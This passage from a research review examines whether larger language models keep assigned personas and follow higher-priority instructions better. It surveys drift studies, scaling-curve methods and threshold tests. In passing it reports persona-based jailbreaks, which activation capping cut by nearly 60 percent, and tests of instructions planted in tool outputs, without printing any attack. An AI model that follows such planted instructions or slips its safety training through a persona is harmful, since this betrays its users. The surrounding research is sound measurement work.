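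The ADHD results cannot show whether small models adopt personas as well as larger ones. The three models with published sizes have 70, 120 and 685 billion parameters, so a threshold at a few billion would lie far below the range tested.

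## Persona drift in long conversations

Larger models seem to keep an assigned character somewhat longer than smaller ones, but the main studies cover at most three model sizes per family, too few to tell a gradual improvement from a jump. One 2024 study reported that larger models drift more. Both results could be right, because the 2024 study mostly tested models with no assigned character.

### Eight rounds and a fading system prompt

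In an early study of drift, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave personas to two chatbots and had them talk to each other. Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds, so 70 billion parameters were not enough to prevent drift in a model of that generation.

The published version, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), links drift to attention decay. When a model predicts the next token, it gives some weight, or attention, to each earlier token, and the system prompt's share of that attention fell as the conversation went on. Some decline is inevitable as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10 percent of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 1 percent in a 10,000-token one. But length alone does not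 explain the pattern, because the measured share stayed almost constant within each turn and dropped between turns.

Attention and persona could weaken together without one causing the other. Li and colleagues therefore tried increasing the model's attention to the system prompt as it ran, without training. This gave a better balance of stability and performance than two other methods, which suggests attention has some effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes attention decay as a hypothesis, and adds that a model's tendency to agree with the user may make drift worse.

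Having two chatbots talk to each other creates another problem, because each can influence the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of one model debated, their replies moved towards a style typical of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. A researcher who compares model sizes by having each model talk to itself therefore changes the partner as well as the size.

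### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by scripting the user's side of the conversation. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion), plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, in two types of dialogue. The user either interviewed the character or made everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

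Every dialogue had more than 100 rounds, each made up of a user message and a reply. Generating a new one for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers reused the dialogues. They cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, where cut i of a dialogue with t rounds came after round

kᵢ = ⌊i × t / 9⌋, for i = 0 to 9

For a 102-round dialogue, the researchers stopped after 0, 11, 22, 34 rounds and so on, up to the full 102. At each of these points, they asked every test question as the user's next message. Because the answers were never added to the dialogue, the testing itself could not cause drift.

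A judge model also rated the replies within the dialogues from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style, and avoiding references to being an AI. All three ratings fell over time. With everyday requests, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, while in interviews they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. This difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens. The kind of conversation therefore matters as well as its length, since interview questions, unlike a request for a recipe, keep bringing up the character.

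As the characters faded, the models returned to their default persona. Their personality scores moved closer to those of the same model without a character, and phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. After the full dialogue, a pattern-finding program found 41 percent fewer word patterns that distinguished in-character replies from default ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing a scheming witch, at first gave dark advice on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds, it refused to help, "even for a fictional TV show".

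The table shows how size affected the change between the first and last rounds.

| Measure | Coefficient for size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity during the dialogue | 13.8 | 5.4 to 22.2 |
| Answers to questions about the role | 17.9 | 12.9 to 23.0 |
| Error in personality traits | −4.6 | −8.6 to −0.7 |
| General instructions | −4.2 | −7.7 to −0.7 |
| IFBench | 1.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |

The first three rows all show that larger models kept their characters better. The fourth is consistent with this, because answers to general instructions improved as the characters faded, and they improved less in larger models, which had stayed closer to their characters. For IFBench, the interval includes zero. Even the largest models drifted significantly.

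A single coefficient for size can show a trend but not a threshold. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also coded size in only three levels: the smaller model in each open family, the larger one, and Gemini, whose size Google does not publish.

The smaller and larger models in a family also differ in other ways. The larger Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4 billion in the smaller one. The two Nemotron models come from different Llama releases.

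### The cost of staying in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character followed instructions less well than the same models without one. The gap was smaller in larger models, with size coefficients of 8.9 (7.9 to 9.9) for general instructions and 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) for IFBench. The general-instruction figure is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests, because it depends on a judge model. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on only 58 percent, where guessing would give about 50. They explain that both answers in a pair were often equally good. The IFBench result does not depend on a judge model.

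This trade-off can mislead anyone who measures only one of the two abilities. In the interviews, models were losing their characters while their answers to general instructions improved to about the level of models without a character. A tester who looked only at those answers might wrongly conclude that the models had learned to combine the two tasks.

Some of the loss in instruction following comes from the characters themselves. The description of HAL 9000 given to the models included his catchphrase, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." When a user asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini answered normally without a character. As the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, it replied that it was not some Disney character's personal assistant, which suits the character but doesn't help the user. If larger models are better actors, their persona scores could rise while their instruction-following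 scores fall.

### Why one study found more drift in larger models

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) concluded that larger models drift more. The researchers tested nine models, seven of which have published sizes. Two copies of each model discussed 36 personal questions, such as what they would most regret not having told someone, taken from a 1997 psychology experiment on creating closeness between people. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the models filled in 14 questionnaires with 40 scales in total, on subjects such as personality, attitudes to money and friendship with their conversation partner. The researchers counted a scale as stable if statistical tests found no significant change.

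By that count, stability fell from 23 scales in Llama 3.1 8B to 6 in the 70B version. This apparently sharp drop is based on significance tests, which are another form of pass/fail scoring, and their results depend on how much data the researchers collect.

The paper's appendix gives a graded value for each scale. It labels these values Q, the statistic of a test for change across the three points, but nearly all are below 0.6, and Q would have to exceed about 6 to be significant. The values are consistent with Kendall's W, a related measure that is 0 if repeated runs show no common pattern of change and 1 if the scores in every run change in the same order. The last two columns below average these values over the six friendship scales and over the other 34.

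| Model | Stable scales, out of 40 | Friendship | Other scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In all three families, small and large models differed most clearly in how they rated their partner. The questions were meant to change this rating in people, so a changed friendship rating is weak evidence that a model has lost its identity. On the other scales, only the Llama family shows a clear effect of size, and its 70B model changed more consistently than its 405B model.

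The small models may also have been stable because they hardly took part. They often replied that, as an AI, they had no family or memories. Larger models invented a life, such as a childhood holiday at the beach or an audition for the school play, and these details became part of the conversation. Choi and colleagues caution that the small models were explaining concepts as an AI instead of joining in. Random variation could also have made a real change in the small models harder to detect, because their answers depend more on question order, as the PERSIST study found.

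No model in this test had an assigned persona, so the most consistent behaviour was to remain the default assistant. Choi and colleagues therefore measured drift away from the default persona, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured drift back towards it. Both results would make sense if larger models are more strongly influenced by whatever character the conversation has established, including one they invented, but neither study tested this directly.

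Choi and colleagues assigned personas in a second experiment, but only to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The number of stable scales in the Llama model rose from 7 to 16 with one type of persona and to 10 with another. In GPT-4o, it fell from 5 to 2 with the first type and rose to 6 with the second. They ran half as many conversations for each type of persona as in the main experiment, which makes small changes harder to detect. The smaller sample may therefore explain part of the Llama model's improvement. The experiment included no smaller Llama model, so it can't show how size affects an assigned persona.

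### Taking on the other speaker's role

A model can also leave its role by adopting its partner's. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI customers negotiate with AI sellers over hotel rooms, cars and supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller, for instance by offering the hotel's packages. GPT-4o judged whether this had happened in each conversation. The rate ranged from 5 to 70 percent, depending on the model.

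Most of these failures would not show up in a test of task completion. About 93 percent of runs ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those runs. A customer who starts arguing for the hotel can still book a room, though probably on worse terms.

In the one model family that allows a comparison, the effect of size depended on the setting. Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 11.5 percent of conversations and the 70B version in 9.1 percent, a small difference of about 0.3 in log-odds over three doublings of size. Both echoed less often than several commercial models, and Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that training matters more than scale. But in a medical setting, with one model as the doctor and another as the patient, the 8B model echoed in 30 percent of conversations and the 70B model in none.

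On average, echoing began around the seventh or eighth turn. That figure partly reflects the length of the conversations, most of which ended before the tenth turn. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer than the rest (9.6 turns compared with 8.7), but a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to echo.

Simple format changes helped without any change in model size. When models had to state their role at the start of every message, the echoing rate fell to about 9 percent in the GPT and Claude models tested. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed only how the conversation history labeled the speakers, so that each model saw its own messages marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. This eliminated echoing, according to human checks, and reduced drift in all three models they tested.

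Luo and Laban also used a graded measure of drift. They asked each model about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals, then converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning:

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity (first answer, answer at turn t)

A score of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. The measure needs no pass mark, but it doesn't distinguish drift from a reasonable change. For example, a character who starts out anxious should answer differently about their emotions after the other speaker reassures them.

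### Measuring drift inside a model

Lu and colleagues developed a continuous measure that reads a model's internal values instead of its text. They averaged these values over replies that the model gave as the default assistant, and separately over replies in which it fully played another role. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

axis = average as the assistant − average in other roles

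A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant persona. The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to that persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. A steady loss of attention to earlier instructions does not easily explain this, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

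The researchers could also hold a model near its default persona by setting a minimum position on the axis. If h is the model's internal state, v the axis and τ the minimum, then

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. The formula changes nothing when the position is above τ and otherwise moves it back up. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60 percent, with little effect on four tests of ability. The same network can therefore hold its default persona more firmly without gaining any parameters.

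The method has not yet produced evidence about the effect of model size. Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, one size from each family and all far above the few billion parameters where others report thresholds. The axis also measures distance from the assistant persona, not closeness to an assigned character. It would probably register a model dropping a vampire role and returning to the assistant persona, but it could miss a switch from vampire to pirate.

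In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real coding sessions to study drift from the default persona in more models. They paused a session at several points, asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best, and then removed the answers from the session. Another model rated how much each reply sounded like the usual assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length.

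In 17 of 23 models, replies after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower than replies after the filler. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not keep growing. Other people's sessions had a similar effect, so the shift seems to depend more on the kind of text a model has read than on the history of one conversation. Neither model family nor the amount of reasoning predicted the shift well.

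### What a drift curve by size would need

To measure how size affects drift, researchers need to separate how well a model adopts a character from how long it keeps it. Let F₀ and Fₜ be its fidelity scores at the start and after t rounds, and B₀ and Bₜ the scores of the same model with no character. Then

share of persona kept = (Fₜ − Bₜ) / (F₀ − B₀)

Suppose a small model falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and a large one from 4.5 to 3.5, and both score 1.5 without a character. Both lose one point, but the small model keeps a third of its persona and the large one keeps two thirds. The formula only makes sense if F₀ is clearly above B₀.

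The apparent threshold can depend on which round is scored, so the whole curve across rounds matters. In the invented example below, the chance that a model drops the character in any round halves with each step up in size, and a model that drops it never resumes it.

| Chance of leaving the character per round | Still in character after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
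| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |

If a company needs the model to stay in character in at least half of its conversations, every size is good enough for 10 rounds, but only the largest is good enough for 100.

Researchers would also have to decide whether each model's context contains its own earlier replies or a transcript shared by all sizes. With its own replies, as in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, one lapse can become an example that later replies follow, and a small difference between sizes may grow over 100 rounds. A shared transcript removes this feedback, but some models will be continuing replies they would never have generated. Running both versions would show how much of the difference between sizes comes from the feedback. Adding a filler text of equal length, as Ding and colleagues did, would separate the effect of length from that of content.

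Above all, the test needs more model sizes from one family, including some below 4 billion parameters, the smallest size in any drift study that compares models within a family. The Qwen3.5 models would be a good choice because five of them, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, already have instruction-following results. Researchers could use them to check whether persona drift also changes near 2 billion parameters.

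## How to test for a threshold

To distinguish between the three positions, researchers would have to apply the same post-training to models of many sizes from several families, and run it more than once at each size. They would then measure on a continuous scale how strongly each model favors the higher-priority instruction or the assigned persona. None of the studies described so far did all of this.

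| Position | Pass rate | Continuous measure | More training on conflicts or personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds are real | Jumps | Stays nearly flat, then bends upward | Does not help models below the minimum size |
| Scoring creates them | Jumps at a size that depends on the pass mark | Rises steadily | May raise the line but adds no bend |
| Training matters more than size | Differs widely between families | Depends more on training than on size | Lets small models catch up with larger ones |

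If the line is steady and its height depends on training, scoring and training could both help explain the apparent threshold. Neither would easily explain a bend that stays at the same model size however the models are post-trained.

### Parameters, compute or loss

People who say that models need a minimum size usually mean parameters, which are easy to look up but a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Training compute takes the amount of text into account. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the number of operations is roughly

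C = 6 × N × D

Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula in their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. Their largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while their smallest OLMo model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2 × 10²² operations for both.

Training loss is the best axis to plot scores against when checking whether model size matters in itself. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal. If a smaller model does worse at the same loss, it may have too few parameters. Comparing losses between model families requires measuring them on the same held-out text, per character instead of per token.

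Another option is to build the axis from test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for 77 base models from 21 families. They reduced scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to three components, S₁ to S₃, which captured about 97 percent of the variation. Within a family, the main component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained more ability than others from the same compute. The log-odds of success on a new task are then

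ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Ruan and colleagues put dozens of models on one curve. They point out that with only five models across a wide range of scale, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. With more models, performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, followed S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues could predict the results of stronger models from weaker ones, including some models released after the predictions were published. They estimate that 10 to 20 well-chosen models would be enough for most such studies.

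Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the method's main component largely stands in for model size, and that the method ignores measurement error in the test scores. The axis could also hide a real threshold. If a model family improved abruptly on every test at 2 billion parameters, its position on the axis would jump too, so the curve for a new task could stay smooth.

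In the *Prescriptive Scaling* study, Zhang and colleagues kept compute as the axis but looked only at the best post-trained models. Their curve for the score that 2 percent of models exceed is

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

where y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. IFEval is one of the six benchmarks and the only one that focuses on instruction following, but it has no conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Models without post-training scored far below the curve on IFEval, while on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, they came close to it. Later models also beat the earliest IFEval curve somewhat more often than expected, so the compute needed for a given score may have fallen.

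A true minimum should hold even for the best-trained models, so a curve of this kind for conflict compliance would be useful. But the upper curve would also be flat up to some amount of compute if no developer had ever taught a model below that amount to rank instructions.

### A continuous score for each item

For a conflict with two short possible replies, the outcome can be

d = ln P(requested reply) − ln P(default reply)

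where the requested reply obeys the higher-priority instruction and the default reply is what the model would otherwise give. Suppose the system message asks for Spanish, the user asks for English, and the question is whether Paris is in France. A small model gives "Sí" a probability of 2 percent and "Yes" 60 percent, so d is −3.4. A larger model gives them 10 and 50 percent, so d is −1.6. Both models fail under binary scoring, but the larger one is closer to complying.

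Measuring the same difference without the system message shows whether the message had any effect on the model. If the small model gives "Sí" 0.1 percent and "Yes" 90 percent when only the user's request is present, d is −6.8. Adding the system message therefore raised d by 3.4, towards Spanish, although the model still answers in English. A model that could not use system messages at all would show no such change.

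Long replies are harder to score this way. Each extra token lowers a reply's probability, so the two replies should be about equally long. A prompt also usually has many acceptable replies, so any one of them can have a low probability even if the model nearly always complies. Researchers could instead score the first token that reveals which instruction the model is following, such as the opening word of a Spanish or English answer. If a model reasons before it answers, they would need to average over several samples of its reasoning.

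For personas, the outcome can be the distance between the assigned profile and the one the model expresses:

distance = √(average of (rᵢ − tᵢ)²)

Here tᵢ is the rating that the persona should give to statement i, and rᵢ is the model's average rating, calculated from the probability it gives to each possible rating. Suppose a persona should rate three statements 1, 5 and 2. A model whose average ratings are 2, 4 and 2 has a distance of 0.8. If the same model's average ratings without the persona prompt are 4, 3 and 4, its distance is 2.4, so the prompt has reduced the distance by about two thirds.

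The profiles should include both high and low targets for each trait. Otherwise, a model could score well just because its default persona resembles the assigned one. Researchers also need to check questionnaire answers against behavior, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did with their models' narratives.

### How many attempts a rare success needs

Some tasks can only be marked as pass or fail, and small models may pass so rarely that their score looks like zero. If the chance of success is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. If p is 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1 percent.

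Drawing a curve takes more than one success. When successes are rare, the margin of error for the log-odds is roughly 2/√k, where k is the number of successes. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 successes, or about 16,000 attempts if the success rate is 0.001. The attempts should also cover many different prompts, because thousands of replies to one prompt only show how a model handles that prompt.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer a question repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until a set number of answers pass. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, where an ordinary test would have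 recorded zero. Using only the smaller models, they predicted that the largest would have a success rate of 5.987 percent on a set of programming problems, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent.

Finer resolution did not remove every bend. Hu and colleagues expected success rates to follow

p = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success rates accelerated more than this formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded, so the shape of the curve was unclear. Hu and colleagues also proved that combining several steps, each of which follows the formula, would slow growth relative to it. Their acceleration therefore needs a different explanation, although each task had only 20 questions.

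Hu and colleagues sometimes let PassUntil stop sampling at the first success. The estimated success rate, 1/K for K samples, is then too high on average. When the true rate is 0.001, the estimate averages about 0.007. Sampling until there are r successes, with r at least 2, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate removes this bias.

The method also doesn't suit tests that a model can pass by guessing. A model that chooses at random between two conflicting instructions follows the right one half the time, even if it doesn't understand which takes priority. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of that rate but wouldn't reveal any hidden ability.

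### A straight line or a broken one

With x as the base-2 logarithm of size and y as the score in log-odds, steady improvement is a straight line:

y = a + bx

A line with one break is

y = a + bx + c × max(0, x − k)

where k is the position of the break and c is the change in slope. The broken line has four parameters, so with five model sizes it leaves only one degree of freedom. It will fit almost any five results well. This is why the change of slope at 2 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 can't establish a threshold by itself.

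Differences between training runs make the problem worse. Suppose scores from repeated runs at one size have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the scores at three sizes, each twice the last, the change in slope at the middle size is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2. The change would have to exceed about 2.4, or two standard deviations, to stand out from chance. Averaging four runs at each size would halve that threshold, but adding test questions would not, since the same trained models would answer them all.

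A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one because researchers can place the break wherever it helps most. A fair test is to simulate many sets of results from the fitted straight line, with realistic noise, and fit both lines to each set. If the broken line often improves the fit as much in the simulations as it did on the real data, the break could be due to chance. Researchers should also try a gentle curve, which could fit a gradual change of slope without a threshold.

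Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, developed a formula that allows for both sharp and gradual breaks. With one break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

where x is now the size itself and y is usually an error or loss. The constant d₁ sets where the break occurs, c₁ how much the slope changes, and f₁ how sharp the break is, with values near zero giving a sharp corner. The formula has six constants, so five sizes could not determine them.

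An experiment with four-digit addition shows that a model's performance may give little warning before it starts to improve faster. Researchers varied the amount of training data and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each amount. Performance began to improve faster at about 415 training examples, but the researchers needed results from at least 720 examples to predict the rest of the curve accurately. A study that stops just below a suspected threshold may therefore miss it.

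### Separating authority from position and wording

A conflict test needs at least the two baselines that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used. One gives the model each instruction alone, and the other gives it both in the same message.

The order of the instructions matters too. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They kept each instruction's text fixed and changed how it reached the model. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first one in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, the share fell to 23 to 63 percent. A baseline that tests only one order could therefore make the system message look much stronger or weaker than it is.

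One comparison isolated the effect of the system role by placing the same labeled instruction first in either a real system message or a user message. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file location, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message. Without reasoning, the gap shrank from 49 percentage points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 17 in the largest. In Qwen3.5, it was 20 points at 0.8 billion parameters and 26 at 27 billion. A researcher who tested only Qwen3 might have wrongly concluded that the gap generally shrinks as models get larger.

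Reasoning can also change where an ability seems to begin. Laddha and colleagues gave instructions numbered priorities and told models to follow the lower-numbered one in a conflict. The table shows how often Qwen3.5 models did so.

| Reasoning | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 51% | 54% | 66% | 73% |
| On | 54% | 70% | 88% | 91% |

With reasoning off, the two smallest models did little better than the 50 percent expected from choosing randomly between two instructions. The 2-billion-parameter model did much better with reasoning on, so its low score with reasoning off does not show that it lacked the ability. The log-odds still rose about twice as fast between 2 and 4 billion parameters as between 0.8 and 2 billion, so reasoning did not entirely remove the bend in the curve. A study of thresholds should test every model size with reasoning on and off.

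A threshold test needs several prompt wordings because one wording may suit models of one size better than another. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines 115 problems on which small models beat large ones with a standard prompt. Llama-3.1-405B scored 41.5 percent on these problems with that prompt and 67.2 percent when told to be brief, enough to put large models ahead. The effect of wording can also differ between kinds of conflict. McCauley and colleagues found that models kept to the system's rule slightly more often under direct challenges from users than under indirect requests (85.8 versus 83.1 percent). In tests with instructions planted in tool outputs, models did better when the user described the desired result than when the user named the tool (71.6 versus 67.7 percent).

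### The same training at every size

Companies rarely publish everything they did in post-training, so comparing their released models cannot separate the effects of size from those of training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes this problem for Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. But base versions of these models are available, so researchers can apply their own post-training to each size.

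The same post-training may still favor some model sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On maths problems, supervised fine-tuning led 54.7 to 51.2 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO led 83.9 to 76.4 percent at 7 billion. A study of thresholds should therefore use at least two training methods. If an apparent threshold shows up with only one of them, the method is a likelier cause than the number of parameters.

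Zhao and colleagues found that training runs of the same size can split into successes and failures, so a test needs several random seeds. If half of all runs succeed, the chance that every run turns out the same way is 25 percent with three runs and less than 1 percent with eight. Researchers also need to check that changing the seed changes the training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the software did not pass the seed to the part that samples the training data, so the supervised runs produced identical models.

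At least three families are necessary to tell a general threshold from a quirk of one developer's models. No single suite of open models meets all the requirements, but several meet some of them:

| Suite | Sizes | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | Many small sizes, with checkpoints | Little training text by current standards |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7, from 111 million to 13 billion | Many small sizes | Same text collection as Pythia |
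| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Checkpoints after each stage of post-training | Only one size below 7 billion |
| Tülu 3 | Includes 8 and 70 billion | Same post-training at these two sizes | No size below 8 billion |
| DataDecide | Includes 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion | Three pre-training seeds at these sizes | Too small to show a threshold near 3 billion |

The details of OLMo 2 come from *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), those of Tülu 3 from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), and those of DataDecide from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

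Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo 2 come in 19 sizes in total. If each family has its own starting level and slope, but all share the position of the break and the change in slope, the statistical model has eight free parameters and leaves 11 degrees of freedom, enough for a serious test of a common threshold in parameter count. But Pythia and Cerebras-GPT may be too weak to rank instructions at any size. If so, the Qwen3.5 base models would be better, though they come in fewer sizes.

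### Fine-tuning as an early sign

Fine-tuning small models can show whether an ability is within reach before it appears in ordinary tests. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described the relationship between performance and pre-training loss L as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

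where B is the score before the ability appears, A is how fast it then improves, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning a model on a task let improvement begin at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further.

Snell and colleagues measured this shift in the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which were still at or close to chance without fine-tuning. They used it to predict the loss at which models would start to improve without fine-tuning, then checked the predictions against the larger models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four tasks. For MMLU and a set of maths problems, they could make the prediction from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. For the other two tasks, they needed about half.

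Researchers could apply the same approach to conflicts by fine-tuning each small model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and testing it on kinds of conflict left out of training. If d rises at every size and more data moves the apparent threshold to smaller models, training is the better explanation. If d stays flat for models below some size regardless of the number of examples, but rises for slightly larger models, the case for a real minimum size is much stronger.

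Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has. Their formula assumes that the slope changes suddenly, so a good fit does not show that such a change exists. Researchers would still have to compare its fit with that of a straight line.
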